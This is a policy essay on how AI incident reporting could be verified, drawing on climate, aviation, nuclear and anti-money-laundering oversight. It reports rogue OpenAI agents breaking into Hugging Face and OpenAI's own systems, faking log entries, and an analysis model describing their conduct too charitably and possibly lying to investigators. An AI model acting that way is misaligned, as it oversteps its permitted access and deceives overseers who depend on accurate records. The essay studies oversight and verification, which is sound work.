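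Near-miss reporting would be the hardest part to put into practice. A developer whose agents run millions of sessions a year might block thousands of forbidden actions, and a regulator that received a report on each would struggle to find the few that mattered. Companies would need a rule for grouping them, such as one report for each kind of failure with a count of how often it happened. None of the seven recommendations requires companies to search their old runs, and a company that never does so has little to report under any definition. An inventory rule would require companies to run a specified search every year and report the result, even if they found nothing.

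### What a safe harbour costs

Companies have good reason to stay silent when outsiders are unlikely to find out. Suppose an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lawsuits if it became known, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it will come out anyway. The law adds a fine of $1 million for failing to report, the most that California can impose for one violation. The expected cost of silence is:

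0.1 × ($10 million + $1 million) = $1.1 million

That is far less than the $10 million cost of reporting. A safe harbour from 95 per cent of the lawsuits would reduce that cost to $0.5 million, and a company that cared only about money would then report. But the people it harmed would lose $9.5 million in compensation.

This is the main objection to safe harbours, and it is stronger where companies already face little liability. Fischer and Presta point out that the American law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI system acts by itself, and that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such breaches. A state that gave reporting companies further protection might give up most of the accountability it had. But if companies face so little risk, lawsuits can't be the main reason they don't report, and a safe harbour would not persuade many of them to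 report.

A heavier fine could have the same effect without taking anything from victims. In the example, silence costs as much as reporting once the fine reaches $90 million. The EU could fine a company with annual sales of $20 billion up to $600 million, or 3 per cent of sales. But a fine works only if the law clearly covers the event, and lawyers dispute whether it does in the Hugging Face case. A heavier fine also gives a company that has already missed a deadline more reason to stay silent. Better checks would help as well. If they raised the chance of discovery above about 91 per cent, reporting would cost less than silence even with California's fine.

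The terms of the protection matter more than the label. A broad version would shield a company from liability for the incident itself. A narrower one would only stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, so a victim could still sue using server logs or witnesses. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation is close to the narrow version, which is fairer to victims but less useful to a company when plaintiffs can use the report to find other evidence.

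Either version could protect a company only if it reports completely and by a deadline, doesn't lie, and repairs the fault. Neither OpenAI's email to Australia nor Anthropic's notice to Philadelphia would have qualified under a deadline of 72 hours after discovery. Regulators would also need to decide whether to give any protection to a company that reports after a journalist calls, which is when Google confirmed its incidents.

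A pilot, as GovAI suggests, could show whether offering companies protection in exchange for reports is worthwhile. The number of reports would be a poor measure by itself, because companies might file many trivial ones to gain protection. A regulator could instead look at incidents that came out through victims or the press and check how many the company had already reported.

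## Who could check AI reports, and what would they be able to see?

To find out what a company has left out of its reports, a regulator needs evidence from other sources. Climate scientists can get it by sampling the air, but AI leaves no single trace of that kind. Still, satellites can spot large data centres, anyone can test a released model, users notice failures, and employees know some of what happens inside.

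### Counting chips from orbit

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, its researchers find sites through news, company announcements and satellite pictures. They recognise an AI data centre by its rows of cooling units, its backup diesel generators and its electrical substation. Computers turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment is a rough guide to how much computing goes on inside:

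power of the computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Calculating the capacity from the water flow stated in a permit document gives almost exactly the same figure.

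The next step is to divide by the power each chip needs. Suppose a building's computers use 200 megawatts, each chip draws 1,000 watts, and the other equipment adds 74 per cent, the figure Epoch AI uses for some servers:

200,000,000 W ÷ (1,000 W × 1.74) = about 115,000 chips

Epoch AI's power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. If it is that close here, and the researchers have identified the right kind of chip, the building would hold between 82,000 and 161,000 chips. They often have to infer the kind of chip from the owner's purchases.

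Permits help narrow the range. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and many local authorities post the documents online, though other countries publish less. For one site in Abilene, Texas, the researchers had six estimates of the power each building used, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

The method can also go badly wrong. The researchers once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Many of the missing sites are probably small.

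Other groups do similar work, but the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies rather than publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The federation also finds that Epoch AI's public method lacks detailed instructions for reading the images, so a government that disputed an estimate might struggle to reproduce it.

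Satellites can observe data centers in other countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimated the site's computing capacity at about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest site, in Tennessee. If governments declared how much computing power they had, others could use satellites to check those figures for the larger sites.

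Checking what the chips do is much harder. At the 40 per cent utilisation in the earlier training example, 115,000 chips could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days. That would be enough to train one very large model or six models the size of the one in that example, but the chips might instead spend the whole time answering customers' questions. Epoch AI often can't even tell which company is using a site, because the contracts for renting computing power are secret.

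### Testing what is on sale

Anyone with an account can test a released model without asking the developer for special access. If a developer reports that its model solves 20 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test, and outsiders get 60 per cent with the same setup, the developer should explain the difference.

A low score from outside testers is less informative because the public version of a model has safeguards and may refuse a dangerous task that it could do without them. Testers can check models with downloadable weights more thoroughly because they can train the safeguards away. But they can't test any model before the developer makes it available.

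Outside checkers may need to know about models that a company never releases. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the July break-in was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Nobody could have learned about it by testing OpenAI's public products or from satellite images, which would have shown only the building.

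### What users and victims notice

In that case, the victim had its own evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

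Hugging Face published a technical account four weeks before OpenAI did, with code and evidence from its own systems. This is the closest thing in AI to an air sample taken downwind of a mine, because OpenAI did not control the evidence. But a victim's records mostly cover what happened to the victim, and Hugging Face's could not show how OpenAI had set up its test or why its monitoring failed.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wants governments to collect evidence from users more systematically. At an online meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October 2026, he proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. The European Commission and 22 countries were involved, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong argued that what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from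 their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also run into "serious failures or near misses".

Under Wong's plan, interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share. They would then explore ways to collect and exchange it securely, find out what works, and only then consider a wider system. The pilot would include events that no current law requires anyone to report. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), which draws on remarks published by the Prime Minister's Office, adds that countries would join voluntarily and that exchanges should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities.

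User reports would be most useful for checking the developers' own reports. If hospitals in the pilot reported serious failures that were missing from a company's filings, regulators could ask whether the company had never heard of them or had decided they did not count.

Users rarely know the cause, though. A hospital that gets a dangerous dose recommendation can't easily tell whether the mistake came from the model, the software around it, or the person who typed the question. It may not know whose model is inside a product it bought. The pilot would also need somebody in each country to receive the reports. At a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo argued that rules aren't put into practice without dedicated agencies to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said that developing countries need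 early help building capacity.

The pilot is still a proposal. In their statement after the meeting, Finland and Norway announced talks among experts from interested countries, but they gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead. Wong suggested that small groups of countries could lead particular tasks, so a few willing governments might be able to start without the rest.

### What employees know

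Of these sources, only employees can directly observe models that a company does not release. They may know that a training run was larger than the company declared, or that managers decided not to count an event as an incident.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a serious danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a problem while working on something else might have to rely on more general laws. The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns. The European Union has opened a channel for anyone to report breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office.

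Companies can also make it expensive for staff to speak out. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024 after it became public.

An employee's tip can prompt an investigation, but a government couldn't enter it in an inventory as a figure. The tip may be mistaken, and an investigator would need the company's records to check it. Employees also can't report what nobody has noticed, and for a week nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents had got into Hugging Face.

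### Who would review the reports?

Specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, already test models before release, by agreement with the developers. Because both are government bodies, they can handle classified information, which few private reviewers can do. Foreign governments might still doubt an institute's verdict on companies from its home country.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes could help with that. The European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists ten participants at the network's launch in November 2024. According to its mission statement, the network plans to develop common testing practices, which may include joint tests and sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". The statement covers cooperation on research and testing, so reviewing one another's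 reports would be a new job for the network.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and request access that may include the source code. These powers apply only if the developer does business in Europe, so they would not help with a Chinese model sold only in China.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is better suited to writing the reporting methods than to checking the reports. Its 40 experts assess existing research and publish a yearly report, much as the IPCC does for climate science. They have no right to inspect anything, and their mandate excludes military uses.

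In September, Singapore's foreign minister told the United Nations that countries need common rules and testing standards for AI and perhaps a new institution, according to *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (CNA, 2026). On 12 October, Prime Minister Wong went further and called for an independent global body, which does not currently exist, that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten the requirements on them, according to *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026).

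The remaining candidates are independent evaluators such as METR, which have the most experience with this kind of work but depend on companies for access.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows what such a review can do. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, did the work and described the terms they worked under in detail. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August, four weeks after they agreed on the scope with OpenAI.

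OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier trouble during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement ruled out other questions, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. A regulator would probably have wanted to ask about the safeguards and repairs first.

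The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and each return visit changed the report substantially. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board.

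They then checked whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. If they had traced all 100, missing agents would probably have written no more than 3 per cent of the messages, by the same rule that applies to rare failures. Inspectors could use this technique in other reviews, but it works best when the two records come from different sources, and here both came from OpenAI.

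The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data instead. They could not question the model that had mainly carried out the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either. The agents had faked some of the log entries.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they used AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues caught the analysis agents making errors and describing the behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

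OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of the model, worth roughly $400,000. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the description of these terms. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. One of the removals they noted concerned how the company had trained and used the main model.

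A comparison with an expert review under the Paris Agreement brings out what was unusual:

| | Climate review with a country visit | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | The climate secretariat | OpenAI |
| Who set the questions | Rules that governments had agreed | OpenAI and the reviewers |
| Time on site | About eight experts for a week | Three people for six days |
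| Main evidence | Reports, spreadsheets and officials' answers | Raw logs and interviews with nine researchers |
| Who decided the final text | The review team | The reviewers, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Follow-up | The next review team checks | Planned repairs were out of scope |

Wijk and colleagues saw much more of the underlying evidence than climate reviewers do, but had fewer rights. As Platformer pointed out, OpenAI did not have to give outsiders this access, and another company could decline. METR had already called for a more regular process. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers in charge.

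### Secrets and rivals

Climate reviewers sometimes see confidential data, but an AI developer's secrets are worth far more. A reviewer who learned how a leading model was trained could save a competitor months of work, so companies will want to limit what reviewers see and publish. The redacted passage about OpenAI's main model is an example of such a limit. Outsiders who don't know how a model was trained can't say much about why it misbehaved.

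Military uses of AI make this harder still. A government might accept foreign questions about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but refuse any about hacking. Refusing only the questions about hacking could be revealing, which gives governments a reason to refuse both kinds.

Reviewers with no ties to the companies are also hard to find. Climate review teams exclude experts from the country under review, but only a few organisations are able to review AI companies. METR's founder used to work at OpenAI, and METR's research depends on developers' cooperation. Refusing fees helps, but an evaluator that offended a company might not be invited back. This risk does not appear to have softened the Hugging Face report, which contains alarming findings and describes its own weaknesses at length. A legal right of access would still be better than relying on an evaluator's integrity.

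The shortage of experts also makes reviewers depend on the companies' own AI. Three people could get through the OpenAI material only with AI, and the AI they used was OpenAI's. A review body with funding could also run a different company's model and compare the two analyses.

Distrust between the United States and China is the largest obstacle to governments reviewing each other's reports. China is not part of the institutes' network or the OECD's company reporting system. Rich democracies have not promoted even their own system strongly. The statements G7 leaders adopted in June 2026 did not mention the OECD's newly updated reporting framework, according to Brookings, an American think tank. China did let foreign experts review its climate report, but they questioned its officials remotely from Bonn, and its emissions were not a military secret.

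### Checking without seeing everything

Researchers have looked for ways to show one party to an AI agreement that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes as the ideal.

One method would rely on sampling. Suppose a developer declares a training run, and its chips record a digital fingerprint of the model at the end of every hour. An inspector picks some hours at random, and a sealed computer that both sides trust repeats the calculations for those hours. If the fingerprints match, the developer did what it declared, and the inspector never sees the model. If the developer lied about 5 per cent of the hours, a single check would probably miss it. With 60 checks, the chance of missing every false hour is:

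0.95⁶⁰ = about 5 per cent

The two sides would still have to build a computer that both trusted, and the fingerprints could not reveal an undeclared run elsewhere.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by RAND Corporation researchers, therefore covers both declared and undeclared computing. It proposes six layers of checks, so that a cheat who got past one might still fail another. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorts ten methods by how much the suspected country has to cooperate, from not at all to accepting special rules for its hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of work by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart includes both checks on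 chips and a way to certify the results of capability evaluations.

Few of these ideas have got very far:

| Check | What it could confirm | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Large data centres that a country did not declare | Private groups do it routinely |
| Records of where chips are | Whether a country holds the chips it declared | Export controls track some sales, but no treaty does |
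| Security features in chips | Which program a chip ran | Some chips have them to protect customers' data; no government uses them to check another |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether a declared use is genuine | Mostly research and early designs |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects | Some domestic laws; METR's interviews at OpenAI |
| Certified evaluations | What a model can do | Joint tests by friendly governments |

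*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford group's report, concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, in some cases with existing hardware. Rules about AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort and large investments in equipment. These conclusions are more convincing because the report deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. But its timetable starts when governments decide to pay for the equipment and let each other install it, and they haven't decided to do either.

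Most of this research is about computing power, and it would help least with checking incident reports. A chip's records might confirm that a training run used 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, but not that the finished model later deleted a customer's files. For that, reviewers would still need user reports, victims' records, employees willing to talk and the right to search a company's logs.

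## Would aviation, nuclear or financial oversight be a better model than climate?

Most people who have proposed a climate-style agreement on AI wanted to copy parts of the climate system other than governments' reporting of their own figures. Aviation or nuclear oversight may seem a more natural model for AI than that kind of reporting. Air accident investigators can take an aircraft's flight recorders and nuclear inspectors can measure a country's plutonium, whereas climate reviewers have no right to search anyone's records.

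### What the climate proposals borrow

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* recommends the Paris Agreement as a model mainly for its breadth. More than 190 parties joined, probably because they could write their own targets. Governments that would refuse common limits on AI might agree to set their own. The essay acknowledges that countries can then promise too little, and may overlook others' failures so as not to draw attention to their own. It barely covers reporting or review, although the Paris Agreement makes reporting compulsory.

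A framework convention is a treaty that sets goals and procedures and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, propose one with an early protocol on safety. Low-risk AI would face no international rules, and higher-risk systems would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could build the next class up, and the most dangerous systems would be banned until safe. The tiers grade the danger of the system, not the quality of the evidence about it. Sorting models into them would require capability results that governments trusted, which the paper's summary leaves to an agency that would set standards and monitor compliance.

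Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, also favour a framework convention but warn that many such conventions have been ineffective. They want a broad treaty with firm duties where states already agree.

By autumn 2026, incident reporting was starting to look like one of those matters. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the president of Finland published with leaders of about 20 other countries, asks for shared reporting of serious incidents. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each called for a common system of reporting or notification, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the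 Dutch government. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. On incidents, they only recognised "the value" of aligning their classifications and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Neither the United States nor China signed either text.

*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) draws lessons from the annual climate conferences for setting binding limits on AI, not for reporting. Governments held the first conference in 1995, before scientists had reached a strong consensus on the cause of warming, and Perlo wants AI negotiators to start just as early. They could draft rules now for dangers that might become concrete later. Perlo also wants them to find out what national parliaments will ratify, which Kyoto's negotiators failed to do. But the Paris Agreement took 21 conferences, and Perlo thinks AI can't wait that long.

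Others would copy the IPCC. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked how the IPCC combines many independent models. They also worried that its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that wanted low estimates, and they expected AI developers to push for low estimates too. A body that wrote methods for AI reports would face the same pressure, since developers know the most about testing their own models.

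*Unmitigated?* (2026) borrows from climate reporting by companies. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for such reporting, separates a firm's direct emissions from those caused by what it buys and sells. The paper would likewise set AI disclosure duties in three tiers, so that not every company has to report on every risk.

### Crashes and near misses in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to other airlines.

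The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, began collecting reports of near misses the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report them to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and crew (*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, 2026). *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) notes that they can report without fear of discipline, except for gross negligence. NASA removes names from the reports and warns the industry. A similar service could have warned other AI companies about the faulty cybersecurity tests this year.

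Governments investigate aviation accidents under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may send experts. A preliminary report is due within 30 days. The sole aim is to prevent future accidents, according to *A Practical Approach to using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2025). The same paper finds that investigators easily recognise an "accident" but have trouble with "serious incident", because the definition covers so many situations. Aviation has had some 75 years of practice and still has the same difficulty that AI laws have with events that hurt nobody.

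ICAO also audits governments to see whether they have the laws and trained staff to supervise their airlines. After a 2015 audit found serious gaps in Thailand, ICAO published a red flag against the country, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO removed the flag two years later, once Thailand had rebuilt its regulator.

Some AI rules are moving in this direction. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve the EU's AI incident rules by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators. India's guidelines already promise that reports to a national AI incident database will carry no threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

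### Counting plutonium

The comparison with nuclear weapons has reached the race to lead the UN, as AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) shows. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards standards, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful research, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. The central calculation is simple bookkeeping:

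missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 780 and counts 316 at the end, so 4 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. An error of 1 per cent in measuring the 800 kilograms received would also be 8 kilograms, so inspectors need the seals and cameras as well.

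The calculation works because plutonium that leaves a plant is no longer there. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so no stocktake would reveal the theft. Chips are more like plutonium because they are physical objects and few factories can make the best ones.

Countries rate nuclear accidents on an international scale from 0 to 7. Officials rate an event separately for its effects on people and the environment, on the plant's radiation barriers and on its safety systems. The highest rating counts, so officials don't have to weigh injuries against equipment failures. An event that harmed no one can reach level 3 if it left the plant with almost no protection. An AI scale could work the same way, with separate ratings for the harm done, the access an agent gained and the safeguards that failed. However, countries rate their own accidents. Japan provisionally rated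 Fukushima 4 in March 2011, then 5, and didn't raise it to 7 until a month after the accident.

The duty to warn other countries came from Chernobyl. The Soviet Union admitted the accident two days later, only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once if an accident's radiation could affect them.

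Unlike most countries, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open to nuclear inspectors. An AI agency that followed this pattern might inspect every country except those two, which have the strongest AI developers.

### Peer review with a blacklist

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and the FATF now covers the funding of terrorism too. In its reviews, officials from other countries study a government's laws, then visit to interview its regulators, police and banks. They rate both the laws and how well they work in practice.

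The FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them, and a "black list" of the worst cases. It fines nobody, but foreign banks treat customers from listed countries as riskier. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its national income. South Africa went on the grey list in February 2023 and got off in October 2025 after completing a long programme of reforms.

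Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, and the reviews don't require an estimate. The method is attractive for AI because reviewers could judge how well a government supervises its developers without measuring the total risk. But the list seems to spare powerful countries. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, yet the country has never been listed.

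### The four systems side by side

| | Climate | Aviation | Nuclear | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of account | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Accidents, usually per million departures | Kilograms of material; accident levels | Ratings of a country's rules and results |
| Who reports | Nearly every government | 193 governments; individuals for near misses | About 190 governments, most with little to declare | Over 200 countries and territories |
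| Speed | Every two years | Notice at once; preliminary report in 30 days | Accident notice at once; regular accounts of material | Full review every six years or more |
| Secrecy | Mostly public | Accident reports usually public; near misses anonymous | Declarations confidential; conclusions public | Reviews public |
| Inspection | Experts check documents, sometimes on a visit | Auditors visit regulators; foreign experts join investigations | Inspectors measure material on site | Foreign officials interview regulators and banks |
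| Consequences | Published recommendations | Public warning; other countries may restrict airlines | Report to the UN Security Council | Public listing that scares off banks |

Aviation's unit for accident rates is the most helpful model for measuring AI incidents. Airlines count accidents per departure because most happen near take-off or landing, so a long flight is not much more dangerous than a short one. Developers could study when in a task AI agents fail, then decide whether to count incidents per task or per hour.

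Aviation's anonymity would be much harder to copy. The American near-miss system receives about 100,000 reports a year, so it is hard to identify any one pilot. With only a handful of frontier developers, readers could often guess which one had lost control of an agent. The nuclear practice of keeping declarations confidential and publishing the conclusions would suit AI better, provided that other governments trusted the inspectors.

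*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) ranks oversight options by how intrusive they are. Self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement, is the least intrusive. ICAO and the FATF go further by checking whether governments adopt good rules and in some cases enforce them, and nuclear-style inspection of data centres would go further still. The middle option looks most useful for AI in the near term, because governments could start it without letting foreign inspectors into their data centres. It would catch a country that has no reporting law, but it would not detect false reports.

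The force of a penalty depends on what the offender needs from other countries. Thai airlines wanted to land in Japan, and South African banks needed to deal with foreign banks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests a similar penalty for AI, in which persistent offenders would lose a certificate and with it some access to other countries' infrastructure. This would work against a country that buys its AI abroad. It would work less well against the United States, because foreign customers might suffer more from losing American models than American companies would from losing those customers. Reporting either of the two leading AI powers to the Security Council would also have little effect, since both hold vetoes. Even against a weaker state, the results can be limited. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) recounts how the discovery of Iran's nuclear programme in 2002 led to sanctions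 and then to the 2015 deal, which the United States later left.

### Few companies, changing by the month

Emissions come from every country and change slowly, while frontier AI comes from a few companies and changes within months. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI affects competition more immediately.

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows how much these models differ in speed. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about it. Under aviation's rules, American officials would have had to notify Australia promptly once they knew. Australia would have led the investigation, with American experts taking part. If the deadline ran from the discovery, a preliminary report would have been due the day after OpenAI's first email. The nuclear convention would have called for immediate notice, if a breach without lasting damage counted as serious enough. FATF reviewers might have asked,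 perhaps years later, whether American law required companies to report such breaches. On the Paris timetable, the breach would appear in a report due at the end of 2028.

This objection rules out the Paris timetable for incidents, but it is weaker against the climate methods, because governments could use common definitions and graded evidence in monthly reports. The lag of about two years comes mostly from collecting national statistics, which developers wouldn't need for their own test results.

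Making the rules also takes time. The first climate reports under common rules for all countries were due 32 years after governments signed the convention. The UN chief has urged nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year (Euronews, 2026). The convention on giving notice of nuclear accidents, adopted after Chernobyl, shows that diplomats can work that fast after a disaster if they ask for something narrow. A duty to warn is easier to negotiate than a shared method of measurement, so AI rules could start with that duty.

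The objection about concentration is partly right. The United States produces roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so the inventories still cover most emissions after its departure. If it stayed out of an AI agreement, the reports would miss many of the most capable models. Perlo notes that India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely to matter as much for AI as they do for emissions.

But a small number of producers can also make an agreement easier. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because relatively few companies made the chemicals that destroy ozone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its success to a clear scientific consensus, available substitutes and help for poorer countries. AI lacks at least the first two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the countries that matter most, the United States and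 China, exchange information first. Other countries could then join using the same standard formats.

In the nuclear system, about 100 states with little or no nuclear material have signed a short protocol that suspends most of their reporting and inspection duties. This is a precedent for asking countries without a frontier developer to report only incidents.

### Combining the parts

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) argues that governments should ask which jobs AI oversight requires rather than which institution it should resemble. They could look to ICAO for setting standards, for example, and to the IPCC for building scientific agreement. Microsoft would be subject to any such oversight, and a loose collection of functions might suit it better than one strong agency. But independent researchers have reached similar conclusions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025)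 describes several proposals for hybrids, and *Beyond Training* finds no complete template in finance, medicines or aviation.

A feature copied from another oversight system may not work without the conditions that made it effective there. Protection for pilots who report is valuable because the FAA can punish those who don't. Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Villalobos and Maas warn that thin analogies can lead to "inappropriate institutional mimicry".

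*Borrowing the Rulebook* (Zaki, Wabnitz and Ryfisch, 2026), a paper for the German environmental group Germanwatch, takes a more careful approach to borrowing from the climate system. It examines what negotiators of a UN tax convention should adopt. Tax is a closer match for AI than it might seem, because neither has an equivalent of a temperature goal.

They would keep regular national reports on standard templates, independent expert review and a periodic assessment of collective progress. As under the Paris Agreement, the procedures would be strict and the substantive goals more flexible. They would change several other things, each because of a specific problem:

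- **Voting.** Climate decisions need consensus, so a few states can block them. The tax talks have already agreed to allow a two-thirds majority on matters of substance when consensus fails.
- **Protocols.** Kyoto and Paris each covered almost the whole climate problem. Tax protocols would cover single issues, and countries could choose which to join.
- **Country groups.** The climate convention's 1992 lists of countries went out of date. Tax negotiators would set criteria and review them regularly.

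They look to the World Trade Organization as a model for enforcement because it can authorise trade sanctions, though its appeals body hasn't worked since 2019. They also see a warning in its practice of letting members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries, since some richer members claim benefits meant for the poorest. They take the idea of an independent expert panel from the Montreal Protocol, where governments have repeatedly adopted the panel's recommendations.

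Optional protocols are the riskiest change for AI. Zaki and colleagues worry that tax havens will stay out of them, so they want the core rules in the convention itself. A government protecting its leading AI developer could likewise stay out of an AI protocol. Negotiators aim to adopt the tax convention in 2027, but the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.
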